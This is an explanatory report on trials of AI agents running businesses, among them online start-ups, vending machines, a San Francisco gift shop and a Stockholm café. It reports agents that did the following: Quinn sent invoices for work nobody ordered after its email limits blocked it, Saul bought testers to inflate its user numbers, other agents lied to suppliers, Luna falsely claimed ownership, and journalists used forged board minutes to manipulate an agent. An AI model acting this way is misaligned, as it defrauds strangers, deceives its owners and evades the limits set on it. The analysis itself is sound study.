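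The sales figures make the difference between the models look more certain than it is, because sales depend heavily on the idea and each model had only five ideas. Four of Fable's businesses sold something, and one of Neon's did. If the two models were equally good at choosing businesses, Fable would still lead by at least this much about one time in ten by chance. A single good idea could have changed which model ranked higher. The trial also began on 30 November, when people were buying Christmas presents, and several of the businesses seem to have been aimed at those shoppers. Santa Picked Up won't sell as well in March, although a permit report may.

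Three days also gave the agents little chance to improve. It takes about 4,000 visitors to each version of a web page to tell a 2% conversion rate from a 3% one, as an earlier example showed. At $2.64 a click, 4,000 visitors to one version would cost more than $10,000, but each business had only $1,000. Fable's websites averaged about 130 paid visits each. With that little traffic, an agent can fix a broken payment button or drop a product nobody clicks on, but it can't learn much from small changes to its prices or wording.

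More time would help some of these businesses, but others would just keep losing money. Faisal reports that Andon Labs concluded frontier models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. That seems fair for Rescheck Desk, which made four sales and lost $134, not counting inference costs, but too optimistic for the ten businesses that sold nothing.

### One agent, one app and 24 hours

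In July 2026, Bottleneck Labs gave an agent an existing business to run, which was easier in one respect than starting one. Its account, *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, describes the agent, Saul, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Saul took over GutCheck, an iPhone app on sale with 61 users. The agent had a Mac mini with full administrator rights, an email address, $250 in a bank account, a $100 virtual card and no limit on tokens.

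GutCheck is a toilet diary for people with irritable bowel syndrome (褚, 2026, *GPT-5.6当老板*). The researchers arranged the App Store permissions beforehand so that Apple's human reviewers would not delay Saul. They also set up a program that repeatedly told the model to continue.

After 24 hours, the app had 66 users and no new revenue. Saul had made 1,129 tool calls and read 320.7 million tokens, or about 284,000 per call.

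Saul began sensibly by checking the company's cash, users and subscriptions. It found parts of the app it could improve but decided that finding customers mattered more. It then spent most of the day failing to reach any. Anti-bot checks stopped it from posting on Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors stopped it from buying ads from Apple or Meta. It sent a lot of email to people who had signed up to test the app. It also asked the founder of a patient forum for permission to promote GutCheck there. The founder agreed and, when an anti-bot check blocked Saul, posted the message for it.

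As the deadline approached, Saul in effect tried to pay people to become customers. It ordered 50 testers from a service called TestFi for $99.50 and set up the campaign to encourage them to pay for the app. In the last 12 hours it also changed the price six times, starting with an offer of $4.99 a year and ending by making the app free.

Saul had trouble paying TestFi because the bank's card system was broken and the session for the virtual card had expired. 褚 reports that Saul spent three hours persuading TestFi by email to take a bank transfer. The trial ended before TestFi was ready to send the app to its testers, so the five new users came from somewhere else, and some might have found the app without Saul. The Mac had also frozen for three hours, an eighth of the trial, because Chrome had used up its memory, which Saul never detected.

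#### The $99.50 loss and the $447 loss

Bottleneck Labs puts the loss at $447, but Saul's balance fell only from $350 to $250.50. The $99.50 difference is exactly the price of the testers. The other $347.50 was probably inference, which the company included in the total when it reported losses from its later seven-agent trial. For 320.7 million tokens, $347.50 works out at about $1.08 per million, a believable average if the model reread most of them from a cache. (Astra's five businesses in MMM-Bench also lost $447 between them, but that is a coincidence, and their figure leaves inference out.)

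If the explanation is right, Saul's owner spent about three and a half times as much on inference as Saul spent on purchases. Even if Saul brought in all five new users itself, they cost $89 each, equal to about 18 years of subscription fees at $4.99 a year.

#### Did the instructions cause the bad behaviour?

Bottleneck Labs summarises the instruction as growing the business as much as possible. The full version that 褚 reproduces was much harsher. Saul was told that this was the company's final review, and that the company would close permanently and its assets would be sold unless revenue and users grew significantly within 24 hours. Money left in the bank and results after the deadline would not count.

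Some online commenters 褚 quotes compared this with departments that spend their whole budget in December to avoid losing it the next year. Under those instructions, buying testers with money that was about to become worthless was a rational way to raise the number of users. Others replied that pressure doesn't excuse deception, and that Saul could have said the target was out of reach. Both points seem right. The instructions explain why Saul spent the money, but Saul was not told to disguise purchased users as demand.

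MMM-Bench scored its agents on profit, so unspent money counted in full toward their score, and the top-ranked model spent almost nothing. Saul's trial gave no credit for unspent money, and Saul tried every idea it came up with. An owner who wants an agent to spend more freely than the first but more selectively than the second has to specify how much it may risk, how long it has, and what counts as a customer.

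Commenters also objected that Bottleneck Labs ran one agent once, for a day, with nothing to compare it to. One called it an advertisement rather than an experiment. The test can't show that agents are unable to run businesses, particularly when a broken card system and a frozen computer took up so much of the day. It is better evidence of what one agent will do when honest methods stop working, because one example is enough to show that.

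### An app with hundreds of paying customers

*Our intern built the first zero-person business*, by the consumer-interview company Listen Labs, reports the most commercially promising result. An intern told an agent that it was a founder and that its goal was to create a viral app using the company's interviews. The agent interviewed people, built something, tested it on real users, fixed the problems and began again. After 2,000 interviews and 100 concepts in two weeks, it released StyleFits, an AI personal stylist that Listen Labs calls "simple and a bit janky". The app attracted hundreds of paying customers.

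StyleFits had hundreds of customers, far more than the 12 sales in MMM-Bench, but it also had over four times as long. Its agent spent that time asking people what they wanted, while Saul and the MMM-Bench agents mostly found out by trying to sell to them. StyleFits also had a hundred concepts, so many of them could be bad, whereas Fable had five, and only one looked likely to work.

A business can have paying customers and still lose money, as Fable's results show. If StyleFits paid more for advertising than its customers paid for the app, it lost money on each customer, and more customers would have increased the loss. Research adds to the cost. For example, if 2,000 interviews cost $5 each and the app has 500 customers, the interviews add $20 per customer. Listen can supply its own interviews at cost, but another founder would have to buy them.

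People also did more than the term "zero-person business" implies. The intern set the goal and chose the research method, and Listen required the agent to build the app on new image-generating models. Within those limits, the agent picked the product, so StyleFits fits the definition of a founderless company if the agent also ran it from day to day. An app like this also needs a person to open its bank and app store accounts. Listen was advertising its own interviews, so it had much more reason to publicise this experiment than one that failed.

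### Companies for sale at $50 a month

Polsia and NanoCorp sell people companies that AI agents run. Polsia charges owners $50 a month and takes 20% of their companies' revenue, so it earns money from the owners and, indirectly, from the companies' customers.

Polsia's monthly fee and its 20% share of sales are equal when a company sells $250 a month, since 20% of $250 is $50. If the average company on Polsia sells less than that, most of Polsia's income comes from people who hope to own a successful business, and if it sells more, most comes from those businesses' customers.

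The best-known figure for Polsia, the $689,000 in the title of Mixergy's interview, doesn't show whether Polsia's customers have successful businesses. If that were a year's income and all of it came from subscriptions, about 1,150 owners would be paying $600 a year each, and their companies might not have sold anything. If all of it came from Polsia's 20% share of sales, the companies would have sold about $3.4 million worth of goods and services.

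Subscriptions can also keep growing while the companies fail. If there are 1,150 owners and each gives up after three months, Polsia has to find about 380 new ones a month to replace them. As long as it does, its income stays the same even if none of the companies ever makes a sale.

Because Polsia takes a share of revenue instead of profit, it can also earn money on sales that lose money for the owner. Suppose an agent on Polsia gets the same results as Fable, and the owner pays for the advertising. Each sale costs $155 and brings in $63, of which Polsia takes about $12.70, so the owner loses about $105. Taking a share of profit would avoid this, but Polsia would then earn nothing from most of its early work.

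Polsia's share is expensive even for a successful company. The agent-run translation bureau described earlier has costs of $90 a job. If it charges $90, Polsia takes $18. A full-time human director costs $20 a job at 6,000 jobs a year and less per job as the bureau grows, so the director is cheaper than Polsia above about 6,600 jobs a year. If Polsia's fee also covers the $8 of inference, the break-even point rises to about 12,000. An owner whose company did well would therefore have a good reason to leave Polsia and hire a director.

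All 15 businesses in MMM-Bench opened with websites, bank accounts and something to sell, which makes NanoCorp's claim that one prompt can start a company believable. But ten of the businesses sold nothing, so the number of companies a platform has launched is a poor measure of its success. Total revenue is also a poor measure if a few companies earn most of it.

A prospective buyer of an agent-run company should ask what the median company on the platform earns each month after fees, advertising and inference, and how much of its revenue comes from strangers. The second question matters because an agent's revenue can include payments to itself. Bottleneck Labs excluded $5 from the total revenue of its seven agents because one of them had paid itself that amount.

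## Agents running shops and cafés for months

None of those trials lasted more than about two weeks, so they couldn't show whether an agent can keep a business going. Whoever runs a shop has to reorder stock, keep promises to suppliers and remember decisions made months earlier. Andon Labs tests whether agents can do this, both in a simulation and in real shops.

### A simulated year

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs one vending machine in San Francisco for a year, starting with $500 and trying to finish with as much money as possible. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders from them by email and moves the deliveries from a storeroom to the machine. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week.

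Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the terms after agreeing to them. Even honest suppliers haggle, and a reliable one can go out of business without warning. Customers can demand a refund at any time. Running the business for a year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, so the agent needs its notes and reminders to keep track of what it has agreed to.

The table combines scores that Andon Labs published in September 2026 with two newer ones from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

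| Model | Average balance after one simulated year (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

Models have improved a lot at this game. Grok 4.3 lost nearly all its money, while Grok 4.7 ended with 21 times what it started with. But Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, so newer models don't always do better.

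Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, partly because it recognised the test and recalled from the published paper that each product had a reference price and a base level of sales. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and a customer's complaint as a possible exam question. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, so it paid 40% more than it needed to for goods. 新智元 reports that Andon Labs blamed the poor score partly on this caution and partly on Fable's weak memory.

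The same model made 11 of the 12 sales in MMM-Bench, where it had to find real customers. The simulation doesn't test that skill, because customers arrive according to a formula and the agent never has to advertise. The agent also doesn't pay wages or deal with a landlord. It pays a fee of $2 a day, or $730 a year, which is less than the $810 of inference that GPT-6 Astra used in a run. The score doesn't subtract the cost of inference either, but doing so would change little at these balances.

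Bad behaviour also has fewer consequences in a simulation than it would in real life. In the September runs, Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. A real wholesaler who caught a shop inventing rival quotes might stop offering it credit, and other wholesalers might hear about it.

### Anthropic's shopkeeper

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop started as a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, the company's messaging system.

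Unlike most new shops, this one didn't have to spend money to find customers, because they worked in the building and were curious about the shop.

Claudius lost money anyway. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others wanted one too, Claudius bought a batch and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic reports that for a while it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

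Many of Claudius's losses came from concessions that people talked it into. It gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. If it had bought a snack for $2 and priced it at $2.60, the discount would have cut the price to $1.95, turning a 60-cent profit into a 5-cent loss. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

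At the end of March it also invented a conversation with a person at Andon Labs who didn't exist, then claimed it would deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic never found out what caused this. The episode lasted about a day and cost the business less than the cubes did.

#### What changed in the second phase

For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering, and an inventory that showed what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025).

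One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before replying to a request for a new product. Prices went up and waits got longer, but Claudius could now meet the terms it quoted. A second agent took over custom T-shirts and other merchandise, and many of those products made a profit.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The shop could easily have lost more this way, since a 25% discount on a $10 item gives up $2.50 and a full refund gives up $10. Seymour Cash denied more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers, but approved about eight times that number.

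Cash was also careless with figures. In one message it gave the shop's revenue as $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, and the gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. On some nights the two agents sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of Cash, the second agent, which Claudius reported to. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared its blind spots, so it would not notice what Claudius had missed. This bears on whether agents can replace a human director.

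An engineer proposed that the shop fix a price in advance for onions in January. Both agents liked the idea, and Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents, under which one side would pay the other the difference if the market price moved. A colleague then told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Another time, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

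#### The journalists who emptied the machine

Anthropic's staff got bored of tricking Claudius, so the company let Wall Street Journal reporters try. The reporters talked Claudius into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*.

The reporters also got around Cash, the boss. One produced a PDF purporting to show that the business existed to bring joy to the newsroom, along with fake board minutes suspending Cash's power to approve spending. Claudius relayed this to Cash.

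The newsroom was an unusually hard test, because ordinary customers don't forge board minutes to get a free bag of chips. A shop open to the public still has to withstand the few who would, especially if they can tell others how they did it. Payment software that blocks any sale below cost would prevent most of these giveaways, since customers can't talk their way past it, but only if the agent can't switch it off.

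### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco, with the agent Luna in charge. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna a corporate card. The company set a limit of $100,000 for fitting out and stocking the shop, according to dev.ua's *AI opened a store for $100,000*. It told Luna to make a profit and let it decide what kind of shop to open.

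Luna, an AI store manager, chose to run a gift shop. It designed the brand, found painters on Yelp, commissioned a mural, set the opening hours and hired two full-time workers. It monitors the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. The stock includes candles, prints, games and books, among them Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

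The AI-run shop in San Francisco stocked a lot of candles, which Bloomberg covered within weeks of the opening in *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Early on, the front windows were empty and the shop had no sign outside. An Axios reporter wrote in *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) that it looked like any other boutique "with mediocre home decor".

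Luna's statements to the press weren't always true. It told Sherwood News, "I own and operate Andon Market", although Andon Labs holds the lease, supplied the money and employs the staff. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post defending the shop against sceptics, Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. That week it had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards and changed the staff schedule. The post may well be accurate about such routine decisions, but Luna's false claim to own the shop makes it a less reliable source on how much help it gets.

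#### Sales but no profit

By mid-August the shop had made sales but no profit, and it was still losing money in September. The news site SFGate visited that month, and Slashdot summed up the visit as "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast".

The shop would need roughly 36 purchases a day, every day, to cover wages and rent, assuming customers spend $30 each time. If its two workers each cost $25 an hour for a 40-hour week, their wages come to about $8,700 a month, or $16,200 with the rent. If half the price of each item is left after paying the wholesaler, the shop has to sell about $32,000 of goods a month to cover that. The estimate excludes the cost of Luna's inference and the money already spent on fitting out.

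A human manager would pay the same rent and might do no better. Many new gift shops run by people also lose money at first, and Andon Labs has no identical human-run shop to compare this one with.

But the owner of a small shop usually also works the till. An agent can do her ordering and accounts, but it can't open the shop or serve customers. If Luna replaced her, the shop would save the time she spent on management but would have to pay someone else to serve customers. The case for removing human direction is therefore weaker here than at an online translation bureau.

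Publicity makes the results harder to interpret. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. If so, the attention may be worth a loss that would close another shop. The publicity also attracts people who want to see a shop run by an AI, and some of them buy something. Agent-run gift shops won't have that advantage once they are common.

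#### The worker who was late

In August, Luna became known for dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. HurumoAI's Megan had already fired an intern, although Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reported that Luna's case had been described as the first known dismissal of a person by an AI manager.

Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit.

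Even then, Luna first proposed a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after further guidance, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, told reporters that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

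People therefore raised the question, guided the answer and carried out the decision. Without them, the worker's lateness might have continued. Their involvement counts as human direction under the definition used so far, even if Luna runs the shop on an ordinary day.

The case is some evidence against the fear that AI managers will be ruthless. Luna was too lenient, as Claudius was with discounts, and Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful causes this sort of weakness. But an agent with a different model or stricter instructions could be too harsh, and one dismissal is little evidence of how agents treat staff in general.

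Reports conflict on how the staff feel. Ynetnews quotes workers who called having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting", while Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, reports that the shop is losing money but its employees are content. Andon Labs guarantees the workers' pay, which probably makes a forgetful AI manager easier to tolerate. A company without such a backer might run out of money and leave its staff unpaid.

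### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, run by an agent named Mona, with a budget of about $21,000. It took in about $5,700 in sales in its early weeks, against more than $16,000 spent. Some of that spending was on setup, so the comparison makes the café's day-to-day business look worse than it was.

Mona's orders suggest that it lacked basic information about the kitchen. In the first week it bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The staff put its stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", according to Willison (2026).

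By November, the larger problem was a lack of customers. On most days the café made fewer than ten sales, and Mona's tokens often cost at least as much as the café took in.

To see how much the tokens matter, suppose each customer spends $8 on items whose ingredients cost $2, and one barista costs $200 a day. With nine customers, the café takes in $72, which is also what the tokens cost. The table leaves out rent and assumes Mona's token use doesn't depend on the number of customers.

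| Customers a day | Sales | Ingredients | Barista | Tokens | Result before rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $72 | $18 | $200 | $72 | −$218 |
| 9, with free tokens | $72 | $18 | $200 | $0 | −$146 |
| 34, with free tokens | $272 | $68 | $200 | $0 | $4 |
| 46 | $368 | $92 | $200 | $72 | $4 |

On these figures, the café needs 12 more customers a day to cover Mona's tokens. Even if the tokens were free, it would need nearly four times as many customers as it has to break even. The 120 eggs probably cost less than the café loses in a day.

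### Which failures a better model would fix

Lost memory looks like the easiest problem to fix. Luna's attendance policy was still in its files, and Luna found it once somebody told it to look. A better model might have looked without being told. A simple program that showed Luna the policy whenever a worker clocked in late might also have worked. Project Vend improved after Anthropic added tools and procedures of this kind, but Anthropic also changed the model during the same period, so it is hard to say which helped more.

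Newer models still forget things, as Fable 5.2's year with the vending machine shows. Owners should probably build important rules into software rather than wait for a model that never loses its notes.

Commercial judgement is also improving, but unevenly. Claudius believed almost anyone, including a colleague who claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted on the name of its boss. Fable 5.2 distrusted even suppliers who were behaving normally. A shopkeeper needs to be more sceptical than Claudius but more trusting than Fable 5.2. Making a model more suspicious won't achieve this by itself, because the model has to tell a forged document from a real one and a bad supplier from an unlucky one.

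The best current models might also avoid some of Luna's and Mona's mistakes. In August, Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wasn't Anthropic's strongest model at the time. A stronger model would presumably order fewer candles and might check what equipment a kitchen has before buying eggs, although a list of the equipment would help any model.

Weak demand is harder to blame on the agent or to fix by replacing it. Once the lease is signed, even an excellent manager can do only so much about how many people walk past. Andon Labs chose San Francisco and signed the lease, but Luna chose to stock things few people needed. A better model might have picked a more useful kind of shop for the same street. It might also have told its owners early on that no shop there would cover the rent, which would have saved money but shortened the experiment.

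The cost of running the agent depends on the model. In Vending-Bench 2, inference for GPT-6 Sol cost about an eighth as much as for GPT-6 Astra. If Mona's bill fell in the same proportion, it would drop from $72 a day to about $9, and the café would need 35 customers a day instead of 46 to cover its costs, excluding rent. The owners could also reduce the bill by running Mona less often, since a café with nine customers needs little managing.

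A better model would probably avoid most of the mistakes that made these businesses famous, and a cheaper one would eliminate most of the token bill, but neither would necessarily bring in more customers. Of the three businesses, only the office shop has made money for a sustained period, and it had customers from the start.

### What the agents did well

Despite the failures, an AI was able to open a shop, which would have been surprising a few years ago. Luna got an empty unit painted, stocked and staffed. According to Fortune (2026), the café's agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, all without help.

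Even the older models seem good at finding suppliers. When a customer asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, Claudius quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. Although it was gullible in other cases, it turned down orders for sensitive items and refused to explain how to make harmful substances.

Permits were harder for Luna. Andon Labs helped with them but otherwise tried to stay out of the way, according to a news report quoted in a forum thread by AbouBenAdhem. Opening a shop requires permits only once or a few times, so a person's help with them costs little compared with a manager's salary. Needing that help is a bigger problem for a company that has no person to ask.

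The tasks the agents did well mostly had a clear end, such as getting a wall painted or a contract signed. They did worse at ongoing work, such as enforcing a rule every week or noticing that nobody wants what the shop sells. dev.ua reports that Luna hired its staff successfully, but that one day later on nobody turned up to work.

Putting an agent in charge of an established business would show more clearly how well it manages, because the business would already have customers and its accounts from the previous year would provide a comparison. Skyfall AI planned to buy a business and have an AI run it, but does not appear to have completed a purchase as of early December 2026.

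## Fraud, spam and other harm done in pursuit of profit

The shops and the café mostly lost their owners' money. In the summer of 2026, seven agents that Bottleneck Labs deployed also bothered hundreds of strangers.

The trial, which the company published in September, was a larger version of Saul's day in charge of GutCheck. Seven agents, each running on a different model, received $300, a Mac mini, an email address, and accounts for banking and taking payments. They had 72 hours and started without an existing business. Their instruction was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

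The agents sold nothing. Inference cost about $2,800 and purchases cost $360. They sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors, none of whom became a user. They also sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431.

Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the trial, one for more than 40 hours in a row. All the invoices came from two agents.

One of these, called G.R. Hawk, ran on Grok 4.5 and sold a CV-rewriting service, ApplyBoost. It collected about 780 email addresses from online threads where job seekers had posted their details for employers. Some recipients replied telling it to stop. One asked publicly whether anyone else was getting ApplyBoost's emails, which were arriving about three times a day.

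Spam like this costs the sender almost nothing, but it wastes the recipients' time. If all 2,797 emails went to strangers who each spent ten seconds reading and deleting one, they lost nearly eight hours in total, worth about $155 at $20 an hour.

### How an invoice became a "legitimate sales action"

The other agent, Quinn, ran on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 and sent $12,350 of the invoices. It began with fairly ordinary marketing for CodeProbe, a service it built to check public code for problems. It wrote free reports on several projects and emailed them to the owners. One developer found his report useful and recommended CodeProbe on social media.

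Nobody bought anything, and Quinn soon reached the limit on how many emails it could send. It paid for a second email service and sent another 113 before that service temporarily blocked it too. Quinn treated the limits as a delivery problem rather than a reason to stop, and decided to send invoices because they would still reach people when its emails couldn't.

Quinn considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive. It reasoned that the recipients had already had a free audit, so billing them for a more thorough one was "a legitimate sales action". It then sent 50 invoices of $49 to $599 each for work that nobody had ordered and that it had not done.

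Quinn went wrong by replacing the question of whether somebody owed $599 with the question of whether they had received a free sample, which has no bearing on what they owe. But each step was small, and Quinn had already emailed these people several times, so it may have treated an invoice as only slightly pushier than another email.

Staff at Bottleneck Labs finally halted the run and voided every invoice after seeing complaints from recipients of the spam. If nobody had been watching, the complaints would have reached only the agents. The staff also stopped G.R. Hawk, which had sent $81 in invoices after hitting an email limit of its own.

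### Why agents do this

Agents can misbehave for several reasons, and a human director would notice some of them much earlier than others.

Quinn's only stated goal was to make money, so annoying the recipients didn't count against the plan. The invoices averaged $247. If one recipient in 50 had paid by mistake, Quinn would have earned more than the other six agents combined. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a more serious hypothetical case, in which a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns to find it has set up a pyramid scheme. The user's mistake is much the same as the one in this trial.

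In simulations, AI agents given a profit goal often cheat suppliers. In Andon Labs' September vending-machine runs, Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of not mentioning duplicate shipments, which is worse than a single lapse because the agent will follow the policy every time.

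A director can catch this sort of problem before it does any harm if she sees the plan. Most people would quickly reject a proposal to bill people who had ordered nothing.

Agents behave worse under pressure when honest methods fail. Quinn turned to invoices only after its emails had failed, and Saul bought its testers as a deadline approached. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) shows that this can happen without a profit goal. Six assistants had to recover £350 for a train ticket after the claims deadline had passed, with simulated recipients answering their emails. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages, 50 of them to one member of parliament's office. Claude Fable 5.1 told five organisations about a private family illness and falsely blamed it for the late claim. Three of the six assistants threatened to go to court.

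In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) studied simulations in which agents ran businesses, many of which went bankrupt. They found that financial pressure could change which tools the agents chose, and that the tools offering relief from it were often harmful, such as dark-web services.

A director would see this kind of trouble coming in the sales figures. The dangerous period is after the honest plan fails and before the agent settles on another. In a 72-hour trial, a director who checked once a day would have had two or three chances to notice that emails were increasing but sales weren't. She could also have told the agent to give up, since an agent ordered to make as much money as possible has little reason to give up on its own.

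Sometimes an agent misjudges what it is allowed to do, and the rules on email are confusing enough to make this plausible. US law lets a company email strangers if it identifies itself honestly and stops when asked, among other conditions, while much of Europe requires individuals' consent first. A human director might also have to ask a lawyer about these rules, but she would know on reading the first invoice that the recipient didn't owe the money.

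*FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) tested 20 models on 159 scenarios based on US court cases and found that the models sometimes committed fraud even after recognising the legal risk. They hid facts more often than they misstated them. For example, an agent might not mention a regulator's investigation to a client, but not deny it if the client asked.

Customers can also talk an agent into doing harm. So far this has mostly hurt the owner, as when Anthropic's staff persuaded Claudius to sell tungsten cubes at a loss. It could also hurt other customers. For example, someone posing as a relative could persuade a translation bureau's agent to send them a client's birth certificate. A director would see a loss like the one on the cubes in the next set of accounts, but the leak wouldn't appear there, so she might not hear about it until the client complained.

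Some of the harm is plain error and earns nobody anything. Mona, the agent in charge of the Stockholm café, ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. On other days it ordered bread too late, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Andon Labs attributed the mistakes to Mona forgetting earlier orders once they no longer fitted into the text it could read at one time. A person approving orders would probably have questioned the gloves, and kitchen staff would have noticed them when they arrived.

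### How far instructions and training help

Kolt found that telling models to obey the law reduced fraud, while telling them to maximise profit or to act on their own initiative increased it. Fraud rates also varied by model, from almost zero to over 40%.

The low end of that range is encouraging, but the average fraud rate depended heavily on what the model was doing. Without added pressure, the models recommended fraud in 3.0% of cases when they advised a user, wrote something fraudulent in 14.7% when they drafted a message, and committed fraud in 21.4% when they acted directly. An owner who gets honest advice from a model therefore can't assume that it will behave as well when it runs the company.

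Even a low rate of fraud adds up. If a firm's agent faces one temptation a month like those in the test, and its decisions are independent, a 21.4% fraud rate gives a 94% chance of at least one fraud within a year, and a 1% rate gives an 11% chance.

Training can remove one kind of misconduct but leave others. Unlike Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to fix prices, but it still lied to suppliers. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases of leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while acting as agents.

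A model that behaves well alone may also behave worse in a team, and agent-run companies usually consist of several agents. Anthropic simulated AI organisations on 12 consulting and software tasks. The organisations did better on business measures but worse on ethics, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026). Dividing up the work might cause this, since an agent that only sends invoices may not know whether anybody placed an order.

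Simulations could exaggerate or understate the problem. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 suspected its trading partners were fake. An agent with that suspicion may see little wrong in lying, or it may behave better because it thinks somebody is grading it.

Software limits are firmer than instructions, but they have to cover every route to the same result. Quinn's email limit worked as intended, but Quinn found another way to reach the same people. A better rule, which few people would have thought of before this trial, would be that the company can't bill anyone without an accepted order, whichever service sends the bill.

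#### A trial with rules

MMM-Bench is the closest thing to a comparison. Its rules banned approaching strangers and required easy refunds. Faisal reports milder misconduct there, mainly false birth dates and promises the business couldn't yet keep. The agents made 12 sales, while the seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial made none, so the rules don't seem to have reduced sales much.

It is unclear whether the rules made the difference, because the two trials differed in too many other ways. The models in MMM-Bench were newer, each business had $1,000 instead of $300, and the trial lasted 77 hours instead of 72. Google Ads also gave its agents a working alternative to spam, and so less reason to send it, whereas the advertisements in the other trial appeared only 76 times in total. Measuring the effect of the rules would require running the same models several times with the rules and several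 times without them.

### Human-run firms cheat too

Nothing that Quinn and G.R. Hawk did was new. Quinn was writing to much the same people as the programmers in the forum thread *Tell HN*, who complain that start-ups take their email addresses from the code-hosting site GitHub and spam them. One had reported this more than five times without seeing any action.

Some of these firms already use AI to send unsolicited email. The Product Hunt complaint *hellocv sends automated unsolicited marketing emails to email addresses* is about a company that offers web addresses to academics. Replying for the company, Opeyemi Awoyemi confirmed that its AI sales tool had emailed academics, but said that they had listed their addresses publicly and that most had responded well. Awoyemi also apologised to anyone who found the emails intrusive. Awoyemi is a person, but the defence is similar to Quinn's reasoning.

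So a human director doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Agents might even cheat less than people, which is plausible because some models have fraud rates near zero.

Agents work faster than people, but this matters less for spam because ordinary mailing software can already send 2,797 emails in an afternoon. A person who spent three minutes on each would need about 140 hours. Unlike mailing software, an agent can first study each recipient's code and then write to them about it. Agents can also move quickly from one bad idea to the next. Quinn went from free reports to $12,350 of invoices in less than three days, without a weekend in between to reconsider.

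The larger difference is that many firms can share one fault. Suppose 10,000 firms have human directors, and each director independently has a 1% chance of deciding to bill strangers. About 100 firms will do it, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. Suppose instead that all 10,000 firms run on the same model, which has a 1% chance of having a fault that makes every copy bill strangers. The average is still 100 firms, but there is a 99% chance that none will do it and a 1% chance that all will. If all 10,000 behaved like Quinn, strangers would receive half a million invoices totalling about $124 million.

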